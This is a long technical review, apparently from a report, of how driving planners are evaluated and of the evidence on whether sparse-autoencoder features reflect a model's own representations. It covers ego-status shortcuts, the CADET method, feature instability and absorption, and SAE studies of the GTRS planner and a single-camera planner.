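Removal tests on driving planners need a measure of driving that would reveal the damage. For several years, researchers mostly compared planners on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, using the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a planner can score well on this measure without perceiving its surroundings.

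They took VAD, a planner that receives camera images and the car's own speed and acceleration, and replaced every image with a blank one.

| Input to VAD | Path error | Collisions | Kerb crossings | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |

When VAD was given blank images, it detected no objects, but its path error rose by only 9 centimetres. Halving the speed reading left detection intact but multiplied the path error by more than eight. A small network that received only the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left" had an error of 0.35 metres, slightly lower than the full planner's.

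Past motion is this informative because cars rarely change speed or direction much within three seconds. A car that stays at 10 metres per second travels 30 metres in 3 seconds. If it accelerates gently at 0.2 metres per second squared, it travels only ½ × 0.2 × 3² = 0.9 metres further, and a planner that also knows the acceleration can correct for most of that difference. The car is driving straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data.

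VAD's path could have depended little on vehicle positions, even if a probe found accurate positions inside VAD and the path error was very low. But the cameras did help, since blanking them raised the collision rate by more than half. Kerb crossings, a measure that Li and colleagues introduced, rose by half.

Averages also hide the situations where seeing the road matters. When a simple planner built for the study was also trained to map the road, its overall collision rate rose from 0.59 to 0.89 per cent, but its rate on turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent.

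The kerb measure also revealed a fault in UniAD, whose optimiser pushes the planned path away from space the model forecasts as occupied. The optimiser lowered collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised kerb crossings from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent. The forecast clearly affected the path, often by pushing it towards the edge of the road. The kerb measure can also mislead, because a planner given a speed of zero as input hardly moves and so rarely crosses a kerb.

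Newer benchmarks put less weight on copying the human's path. Wu (2026), in *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions*, gives the formula for NAVSIM, the benchmark that PRIX and ForeDrive used:

score = C × D × (5P + 5T + 2K) / 12

Here C stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, D for staying on drivable ground, P for progress, T for time to collision and K for comfort. C and D multiply everything else, so a path that leaves drivable ground (D = 0) scores zero even if it is only half a metre from the path the human drove. Other road users in NAVSIM don't react to the car, but in Bench2Drive the planner drives in the CARLA simulator, where a mistake changes what happens next.

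Such tests can lead to different conclusions about what a planner needs. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Li, Li and colleagues at Baidu ran their own planner in CARLA and set its inputs to zero one at a time. Removing the features computed from cameras and lidar made the driving much worse. Removing the separate list of obstacles made no significant difference, perhaps because the planner could also find the obstacles in the camera and lidar features. The team had randomly hidden inputs during training to discourage shortcuts, so the planner's dependence on the scene may come as much from its training as from the harder test.

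### Removing one road user at a time

A planner that scores well on any of these benchmarks could still be braking for the wrong things. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (June 2026) present a way to check this without retraining the planner. They tested SparseDrive, which represents each detected road user as a separate list of numbers. They set each list to zero in turn, reran only the planning stage, and measured the relative change in the planned path, which they call the road user's influence.

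They then used a formula to estimate whether physics allows the road user to matter:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence, and π is how much the road user's position and expected movement overlap the car's corridor. The value of τ rises towards 1 as a possible collision gets closer in time, and ω is a weight for the type of road user. For another car directly ahead, detected with confidence 0.9, with π = 1 and ω = 1, ρ is 0.9. For a van parked well off the road, π and τ are both zero, so ρ is zero. Guo and colleagues counted road users with ρ of at least 0.6 as relevant and those below 0.2 as irrelevant.

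Over 81 frames with 4,016 detected road users, the average influence was 0.046 for relevant ones and 0.005 for irrelevant ones, a ratio of about 9.5. SparseDrive's plans therefore depend mostly on road users that could affect the car, which a probe alone could not have shown.

In individual frames, though, an irrelevant road user sometimes moved the plan as much as a relevant one typically did. The most influential irrelevant road user in each frame had an influence of 0.048, averaged over frames. Comparing the largest of several dozen values in each frame with the average for relevant road users may exaggerate the problem. A fairer comparison would use the most influential relevant road user in each frame. Still, if the physics formula is right, a parked van should have almost no influence in any frame.

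CADET flags a road user if its influence is high relative to the most influential one in the frame and ρ is low. Removing all flagged road users from SparseDrive raised the average path error only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that path error can't show a change in what a planner relies on, which agrees with the blank-camera result. But their own measure of stability also hardly changed, from 0.887 to 0.896, and they describe that figure as an upper bound on the improvement. The slightly larger path error might also mean that some flagged road users provided useful information.

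Nobody knows which of SparseDrive's dependencies are mistaken, so Guo and colleagues also built a benchmark with known false dependencies. They generated 400 artificial scenes and a mock planner designed to brake for real hazards, but also for roadside mailboxes in any weather and for billboards in sunshine. CADET identified these false dependencies with an F1 of 0.92. The next-best method, which flagged every object with a large influence on the planner, scored 0.50 because it also flagged the real hazards. Flagging every object that the physics formula rated irrelevant scored 0.31, since most of those objects were trees that the planner ignored.

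### When physics is a poor judge of relevance

The mock planner's bad habits involve stationary objects that are mostly off the road, which the formula catches well. In real traffic, an object that can't hit the car may still be informative. If the cars in the next lane stop for no visible reason, somebody may be crossing in front of them. A ball rolling along the pavement suggests that a child may follow. A planner that slowed for these reasons would be making the kind of unstated prediction this report is about, but CADET could count that as a fault.

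Guo and colleagues report a milder version of this problem. Their method occasionally flags a slow, distant car that is about to cut in, because the formula doesn't yet classify it as a hazard. A planner that anticipated the cut-in before that point would look worse as a result.

CADET also checks for only one kind of error. Overlooking a road user that matters is at least as dangerous, as with the cyclist in the CW-Net trial, for whom the planner had no input. The two measurements could reveal such cases, but CADET's score is zero whenever ρ is high. Removing road users one at a time can also miss dependencies. If the planner would brake for either of two pedestrians crossing together, removing one would change nothing.

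I would treat a flag as a reason for an engineer to look at the scene, and the ratio of 9.5 as a rough description of one planner on 81 frames.

### A better forecast and the same path

Even when a planner uses an internal forecast, improving the forecast may not improve the driving. Wu's September 2026 study examined a planner that generates 32 candidate paths, scores each and follows the highest-scoring one. The planner makes internal predictions of how candidate paths would do on each component of the driving score. In one experiment, training reduced the error of these predictions from 0.705 to 0.530, but the actual driving score of the chosen paths went from 0.963 to 0.961.

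In a smaller test, the forecasting error fell from 0.0527 to 0.0329, but the planner chose the same path as before in all four validation scenes, even though the candidates included better paths.

Score margins explain how this can happen. Suppose a planner gives three paths these scores before and after its forecast improves:

| Path | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
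| B | 0.84 | 0.89 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |

All the scores have changed, and all may be more accurate, but the planner still follows A. B started 0.06 behind and gained only 0.04 on A, while C started 0.20 behind and gained 0.14. In general, path b can replace the current choice a only if

(change in b's score) − (change in a's score) ≥ a's old score − b's old score

It must also rank above every other path. But the prediction error can fall when any path improves, including bad ones that the planner was never going to choose.

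If the choice does change, the new path still has to be better. Wu splits the average gain into two parts:

average gain = share of scenes where the choice changed × average gain in those scenes

In one test of adjusted scores, the chosen path changed in 4 of 64 scenes. One of the four new paths scored 0.0068 higher than the path it replaced, and the other three scored the same. The average gain over all 64 scenes was about 0.0001.

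Small tests can make such gains look larger than they are. Another version of the planner, trained to forecast the future, beat its reference by 0.0091 on the first 512 scenes and by 0.0025 on 2,048. On all 12,146 scenes, it was 0.0007 behind, and the uncertainty range included zero.

Wu studied one family of planners on one benchmark, and the fall from 0.963 to 0.961 is too small to show that better predictions made the driving worse. ForeDrive gives some support from another planner, where more accurate forecasts didn't lead to better driving either. The margin explanation applies only to planners that choose from a list. A planner that computes its path directly has no threshold to cross, so even a small change in a forecast could move the path slightly, provided the later layers use the forecast.

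## Are sparse features the model's own or products of the method?

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of features from any large set of activations, whether or not the model itself uses such features. A language model can then find a plausible name for many of them. A feature named "cut-in" might be part of how a driving model represents the road, or it might be a fragment of a quite different representation that the autoencoder separated out because its training rewards using few features to describe each activation.

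If a feature belongs to the model, it should outperform a random one, reappear in a second training run, and be active whenever its concept is present. Critics have tested all three expectations, with mostly discouraging results.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Each feature in an autoencoder has an encoder direction, which determines the activations that switch it on, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) stopped autoencoders from learning one of these directions and measured how much worse the autoencoders became. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features.

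In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and fixed, so the autoencoder can learn only when to use them. In the soft-frozen version, they can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the frozen-encoder version, each feature responds to a fixed random direction, and the autoencoder learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

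| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Variance explained measures how accurate the reconstruction is. The probing score measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession, and guessing would score 0.5. For the editing score, the researchers copied feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and checked whether the model's predictions then put Paris in Japan but kept French as the language spoken there.

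A language model also described 200 features from each version and predicted from the descriptions which passages would activate them. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the trained features and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen ones. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7, but some of those seemed to represent abstract ideas.

These results cast more doubt on the scores than on the features. The soft-frozen directions are also not entirely random. A direction made of 0.8 of a random direction and 0.6 of a meaningful one at right angles to it meets the 0.8 limit, yet has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the meaningful one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves much less room to learn, the probing score fell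 only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

The encoder also learned freely in both decoder versions. Descriptions and probing depend on when a feature is active, so the frozen encoder is the fairer comparison for them. It did worse on both. Across several layers and two language models, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

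Their other experiment is harder to rebut because they knew the true features. They invented 3,200 features, packed them into 100 dimensions with about 20 present at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the resulting data. When the features varied widely in frequency, as they do in real text, all four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The TopK autoencoder recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. A rare feature, such as one for a wrong-way driver, would probably be missing from such a dictionary even if the reconstruction looked good.

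Korznikov and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in which Heap, Lawson and colleagues found features in transformers with random weights. Such a transformer has learned nothing, but the text it processes still has structure. Some features that researchers find in trained models may likewise describe the text more than the model.

### Different seeds, different features

A number called the seed sets the random weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity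 of at least 0.7 in both cases.

By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the small model Pythia-160M shared only 42 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. The threshold is not strict, since directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to short groups of letters inside longer words.

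Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of autoencoders grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If the model had a fixed list of features, far too long for one dictionary, and each run found a different selection, new runs should gradually stop finding new features. The result is therefore some evidence against a fixed list that researchers could complete by training more dictionaries.

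Larger dictionaries overlapped less, as did those that allowed more features to be active at once, while longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones did, and earlier studies of small dictionaries with that penalty had found more than 90 per cent of features in common.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on part of the data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so a researcher who checked only reconstruction would have stopped training when nearly all the features did not yet closely match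 the reference.

One reply to these findings is that the unstable features matter little. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that such features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do reappear from run to run. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same field with differently oriented axes and get different coordinates. On this account, the subspace belongs to the model, but the axes that researchers name come from the autoencoder.

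### The "S" feature that misses "short"

A feature that seems to represent a concept can still fail to activate on some examples of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected its first letter.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then s + t. A dictionary could rebuild it in two ways:

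| Dictionary | Active features on "short" | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for s, one for t | Both, each at strength 1 | 2 |
| One feature for s, one for (s + t)/√2 | Only the second, at strength √2 | 1.41 |

Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. TopK also favours the second, because it leaves room for one more feature. The more specific feature has absorbed the general one, which now means "starts with S, except where another feature already covers it".

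Chanin and colleagues confirmed that this had happened in Gemma. The dictionary had a separate feature for the word "short", whose direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for "S". That was about a fifth of the main feature's similarity, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of "S". Removing it reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other feature. Removing it had little effect when the researchers first took the "S" part out of its direction.

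They got the same result with four invented features in 50 dimensions, where their directions did not need to overlap. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the first absorbed the second.

Absorption differs from splitting, where a large dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. One dictionary, for example, had separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a small "l". This does no harm, since a researcher can find both and combine them. With absorption, the exceptions follow no pattern anyone would guess from the feature's name. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds made by Google DeepMind, and found it more often in larger and sparser ones.

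This is the clearest example of a product of the method, because the probe shows that the activation contained the missing information. It probably explains some of the poor matches between features and first letters that Zhang and colleagues found in the same model. An alarm based on a "pedestrian" feature could similarly miss a child on a scooter if a separate feature for "child on a scooter" had absorbed part of the "pedestrian" feature.

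### When recovery is possible

Two theories address when an autoencoder can find a model's true features, if the model has any. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that recovery is exact when features are so rare that two almost never occur together. Otherwise, recovery generally fails, even without a sparsity penalty.

One of their examples has three features in a layer with two entries. The first feature has its own entry, and the other two share the second entry with opposite signs. If the features are rain, a cut-in and roadworks, with strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The best autoencoder then gives them strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it misses the roadworks and makes rain look like the most important feature, although it was the weakest.

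However, the layer itself has lost the information, as it did when the three directions cancelled in the triangle example. The autoencoder has failed to recover the situation on the road, but it has not missed anything that the model's later layers could still recover from that layer.

Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight in training to entries that mix several features. On Pythia-160M, this raised the accuracy of predictions from feature descriptions in all 12 layers, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The gain is modest, and partly random dictionaries also do well on this kind of score.

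Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic because they assume that the true features, which they call atoms, point in directions spread out well enough to stay distinguishable when several are present. This rules out the opposite directions in Cui and colleagues' example. They prove that if the atoms also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the list of atoms is unique in the sense that any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features.

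For example, a dictionary might have a single feature for "cut-in in the rain". This saves space if cut-ins and rain usually occur together, but the dictionary then needs a second feature to subtract the rain when describing a cut-in on a dry road.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom. Peng and colleagues proved that a small dictionary should still recover the most common atoms, and more of them as it grows, if the number of active features is suitable. The theorem guarantees recovery for only a small fraction of the dictionary, though simulations did much better. Peng and colleagues tested the theorem's three predictions on two models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search.

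They predicted that many features of a small dictionary would reappear in all larger ones. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features reappeared at every larger size up to 131,072. They also predicted that dictionaries trained on different texts would share features, and between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, had a median match of 1 per cent.

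The third prediction is that if a general feature splits into specific ones and disappears as the dictionary grows, it will come back in a dictionary large enough to hold them all. Peng and colleagues followed a feature for text beginning with "a". The table shows how often it was active on three of the two-letter beginnings it should cover.

| Features in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
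| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature did come back, but the largest dictionary could also use 128 features at once, compared with 32 for the two smaller ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could also use 128. Too strict a limit on active features may therefore have caused the dip, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser dictionaries absorb more. But relaxing the limit reduced the overlap between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's tests.

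These results make it hard to dismiss all sparse features as accidents of training. They don't show that the models use these features, because a stable feature could reflect a regularity in the text that any good representation would preserve. About 11,000 features in the two largest dictionaries, one for each model, were active on much the same texts, but this could be true whether or not the models use them. Nobody has yet reported the same three tests on the middle layers of a chatbot, where most of the instability and absorption appeared.

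### Concepts that form a circle

Both theories assume that each feature is a single direction. The days of the week don't fit this well, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. A model that placed them along one direction from 1 to 7 would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. Language models place them roughly on a circle, which takes two directions. With seven equal steps around the circle, Monday could be at (1, 0), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43).

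Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curved shapes, or manifolds, for colours, temperatures, ages and years in Llama 3.1 8B. The shapes affect what the model writes. When they gradually moved an activation from the average position for one day to the average position for the next, the probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly.

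An autoencoder can represent such a circle by using the same few features for every day, which the paper calls capture. It can also tile the circle with narrow features that each cover one stretch, such as one feature per day. The five types of autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues tested did something in between, spreading each shape over many partly redundant features, far more than its dimensions required. When the shape represented calendar years, some features followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others followed the decade.

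This offers a different explanation for the instability between seeds. One run might divide the week into Monday to Wednesday and Thursday to Sunday, and another might separate working days from the weekend. Both could reconstruct the circle well while sharing almost no features.

It would also explain why steering with single features often works badly. Suppose a researcher wants to turn Wednesday into Thursday and adds the direction for Thursday:

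(−0.22, 0.97) + (−0.90, 0.43) = (−1.12, 1.40)

The result lies halfway between Wednesday and Thursday and 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. The later layers never receive such an activation in normal use. To reach Thursday, the researcher would also have to remove some of Wednesday.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of features that tend to occur together or exclude each other. Their method found the known groups for temperature and colour, and a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They warn that the method is unreliable when one feature is part of several shapes.

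They haven't shown how much of the instability comes from curved concepts. One of Paulo and Belrose's unshared features responds to country names in court citations, which don't seem to lie on a curve. Peng and colleagues also dispute that curved shapes need a new theory. Ordinary features can produce such a shape if neighbouring ones tend to be active together, and small sets of features in the group's dictionaries reproduced the curves for dates and colours. Either way, a single feature may be only one piece of a concept, so a researcher who names it in isolation may get it wrong.

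### Known concepts and unknown ones

Practical tests of sparse autoencoders have disappointed many researchers. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for them on practical tasks and said it was giving the research lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite these results and a 2025 paper by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, as evidence that sparse features generalise poorly or lose to other methods. In the first-letter tests, Chanin and colleagues likewise found no features that matched a simple probe in any of the Google DeepMind dictionaries they examined.

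A probe has an advantage in such comparisons because researchers train it on the concept they will test, while the autoencoder has to divide its dictionary among everything in the text. A probe is the obvious choice for an engineer who already knows what to look for and has examples.

Peng, Movva and colleagues gave the usual reply in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Many of the faults described above matter less for discovery. A feature that misses some examples of its concept can still point researchers to something nobody had thought of, and they can then collect examples and train a proper probe. Anthropic's researchers work partly in this way when they investigate worrying behaviour.

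### What activates a feature and what it does

Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it, and then expect the name to also describe the feature's effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this expectation on three dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. If the feature has a consistent effect, the changes should point in the same direction each time.

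They distinguish value-like features from pointer-like ones. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that followed it. They chose the value-like features with the editing test for cities, and the pointer-like features by looking for ones active in nearly all examples of copying, labelling, rule-following and translation tasks.

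| Effect of removing the feature | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| Always in one direction | 25 | 3 |
| Another simple pattern | 2,058 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern the method could classify | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

About one value-like feature in 400 behaved like a dial. Roughly a fifth had some other simple pattern, usually one involving a few directions together. These counts come from one layer of one fairly small model and depend on the researchers' thresholds, but single-direction effects were rare in all three types of dictionary.

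The features did affect the model's accuracy, however. In the labelling task, Hoang and colleagues removed nine pointer-like features from a TopK dictionary, and accuracy on examples the model had got right fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine other features of similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average.

A feature can therefore be the model's own even if its effect varies. A feature that helps copy a word, for example, should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next. An implicit prediction could work the same way. If a driving model had a feature meaning "the car I am watching is about to move over", removing it should shift the path left in some scenes and right in others. A researcher who tested only for a consistent shift could easily conclude that the feature did nothing.

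## What sparse features have shown in driving models

Researchers can check a feature's effect on a driving model directly by measuring how hard the planned path brakes or how far it turns. Two groups did this in 2026 with research planners that score many candidate paths and follow the highest-scoring one. Both found features that people could name and features that changed the driving, but a feature's name was often a poor predictor of its effect.

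### A dictionary in front of the scoring stage

In July 2026, Franz Motzkus and Sebastian Bernhard, of the German car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, examined two planners called GTRS and iPad in *Driving the Wrong Way*. Most of their results concern GTRS, which predicts how each candidate path would do on each part of the NAVSIM driving score. It has separate output heads for progress, staying on drivable ground, collisions and traffic lights. The researchers wanted to know what these explicit predictions were based on.

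The sparse autoencoder sits just before the heads, where GTRS has a separate activation for every candidate path, so two paths through the same scene can have different active features. Several dictionaries were tested by running the planner on the activations each one rebuilt. The original planner scored 0.524.

| Features | Active at once | Variance explained | Match with speed, acceleration and command | Driving score |
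|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.710 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.757 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.845 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.801 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.760 | 0.552 |

The fourth column gives the average correlation between each reading of the car's own state, such as its speed, and the feature that best matched it. This average was highest with 256 features. The car drove better with larger dictionaries, but they spread speed and direction over more features, so no single feature followed them as closely. Motzkus and Bernhard also worried that large dictionaries would memorise particular drives, because NAVSIM contains many moments from the same recordings. They chose the dictionary with 256 features. A quarter of its features are active for each path, which makes it far less sparse than the dictionaries for language models.

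The last column matters for judging their later results. A dictionary that explained 98.1 per cent of the variance cut the driving score by 0.106, while another that explained 99.2 per cent raised it by 0.028. The score is evidently sensitive to small changes in the activations, even ones that nobody chose for their meaning.

### Naming the features

The researchers named some features from their strongest examples. They also grouped features with similar activity and named each group, which is quicker. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other traffic, and another to driving on straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type or colour.

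They then traced a feature's influence back to the camera image, producing a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. These maps can mislead, because a feature for weather or lighting has no particular place in the picture, and the design of GTRS's image network tended to make the maps highlight the centre whatever the feature was. As a further check, they removed whole inputs. Removing the rear camera from the iPad planner changed none of the planner's features, so it had apparently learned to ignore that camera.

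A feature can also be active without favouring the path the planner chooses. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active, but it counted against the chosen path, which went straight on.

Motzkus and Bernhard judged that naming every feature is generally infeasible, because there is no guarantee that each one corresponds to a well-defined concept. Engineers could still use the named features to investigate a particular decision.

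### The car ahead and the traffic light

To measure how features affected the heads, the researchers replaced one feature's strength with its average over the data and recorded how much each head's output changed. They did this for the group of features that responded to a car ahead, using the ten scenes that most activated each feature.

These features affected every head. Some of the effects make sense, since a car ahead limits progress and can be hit. But feature 58 also affected the prediction of whether the path would obey traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner learned a correlation, because a car close in front often means there is a junction or a light. If so, the planner could misjudge a red light when no car is waiting at it.

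The test shows that the feature affects the traffic-light prediction, but this may not be a mistake, since a car stopped ahead is useful evidence about a light hidden by a lorry. The feature may also respond partly to junctions, which would make "car ahead" too narrow a name. Comparing how it responds to close cars at junctions and on open roads would help to test this.

When the researchers repeated the analysis for paths likely to hit the car ahead, the same group of features had much more influence on the collision heads, which is how a good planner should work. The result also shows that the features indicate that a car is in front, and the heads use them to predict what would happen if the planner followed a particular path.

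### Three silenced features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve the planner by setting three features to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it and had considerable influence.

| Measure | With the dictionary | Three features silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
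| Staying on drivable ground | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited planner also beat the original, which had scored 0.524 without a dictionary. The gain is large for a change that needs no retraining. But the researchers chose the three features for their effects, without saying what they stood for, so the gain doesn't show that understanding a concept helped fix a fault. The traffic-light score, where they had found the suspicious correlation, hardly changed.

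They report these results on NAVSIM's evaluation data and don't mention a separate set of scenes for choosing the features. If they chose the features and measured the gain on the same scenes, some of the gain may not carry over to new roads. The risk is smaller than if they had tried many combinations and kept the best, because they started from the features' influence on the heads. A test on new scenes would be easy to run and would show whether the gain carries over.

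They also did not silence three other features of similar strength for comparison. The unedited dictionary with 1,024 features scored 0.552, so disturbing the activations can by itself raise the score above the original planner's. The edited planner scored 0.069 higher than the original planner but only 0.041 higher than the unedited dictionary.

Some of the gain probably comes from driving more cautiously. In the simpler NAVSIM formula given earlier, a fall of 0.1 in progress lowers the part in brackets by only 5 × 0.1 / 12 = 0.042, while raising the drivable-ground score from 0.746 to 0.875 multiplies the whole result by 1.17. A planner that drives a shorter distance has fewer chances to leave the road, and the researchers' examples show risky, fast paths being replaced by more moderate ones. A simple penalty on fast paths might have achieved much of the same improvement.

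The paper calls this better closed-loop behaviour, but NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark, as the paper says elsewhere. The experiment does show that a few features can strongly affect which path GTRS selects.

### A planner with one camera

In October 2026, Gagvani and colleagues published a study of a smaller planner they had built. It receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion, and a route command of straight, left or right. The planner combines the past motion and the command into a query, a list of 384 numbers, and updates it with information from the image in four stages. It uses the final query to generate 50 paths covering the next five seconds, predicts each path's error, and follows the path with the lowest predicted error.

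The researchers trained a separate dictionary on the query after each stage and mostly studied the last dictionary, which had 384 features, of which 24 could be active at once. A dictionary with no more features than the activation has dimensions can't fully separate features in superposition.

Grouping features that tended to be active in the same scenes produced four clusters, containing 161 features in all. One was most active when the car was slow or stopped with a command to go straight, another when it was going straight at speed, and the other two in slow left and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route command with 98.3 per cent accuracy, although the dictionary was trained without labels.

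The command was one of the planner's inputs, so this result shows only that the command was still easy to find after four stages, not that the planner had worked out where the car should go. Most scenes were also straight. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent on straight scenes, 92.9 on left turns and 86.4 on right turns. For these to average 98.3, between 78 and 89 per cent of scenes must have been straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right in that share of scenes.

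The number of clusters also depended on how strongly two features had to correlate to be linked. A looser threshold merged 238 features into one cluster, and a stricter one gave six clusters, though the main four remained. A different grouping method put 94.3 per cent of the features in the same clusters.

### How much comes from the image

The query already contained the command and past motion, so Gagvani and colleagues needed to show that the features also depended on the road. They ran each of 9,000 images through the planner six times, pairing each of the three commands with each of two invented histories, one of a stopped car and one of a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then measured how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

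| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Command and past motion together | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image with command | 7.2% |
| Image with past motion | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The last three rows, which add up to 18.5 per cent, are interactions, where the effect of the image depends on another input. For example, a side road on the left may matter only if the command is to turn left. The image therefore contributed to about a third of the variation, and the other two-thirds did not depend on what the camera saw.

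These shares reflect the experiment's design more than ordinary driving. The researchers paired every image with all three commands, including ones that may have made no sense on that road, and compared a stopped car with a moving one. Smaller speed differences would probably have increased the image's share. But the features clearly aren't just copies of the command and past motion, which was possible because planners can score well using past motion alone.

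### Turning a green light red

The researchers next edited individual objects in the images. An object detector listed what was in each scene, a vision-language model suggested a change that would fit, and an image editor made it. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. The edits turned a green light red in 193 images, added a pedestrian in 145, and added a stop sign in 46. The past motion and command stayed the same, so any change in the features had to come from the image.

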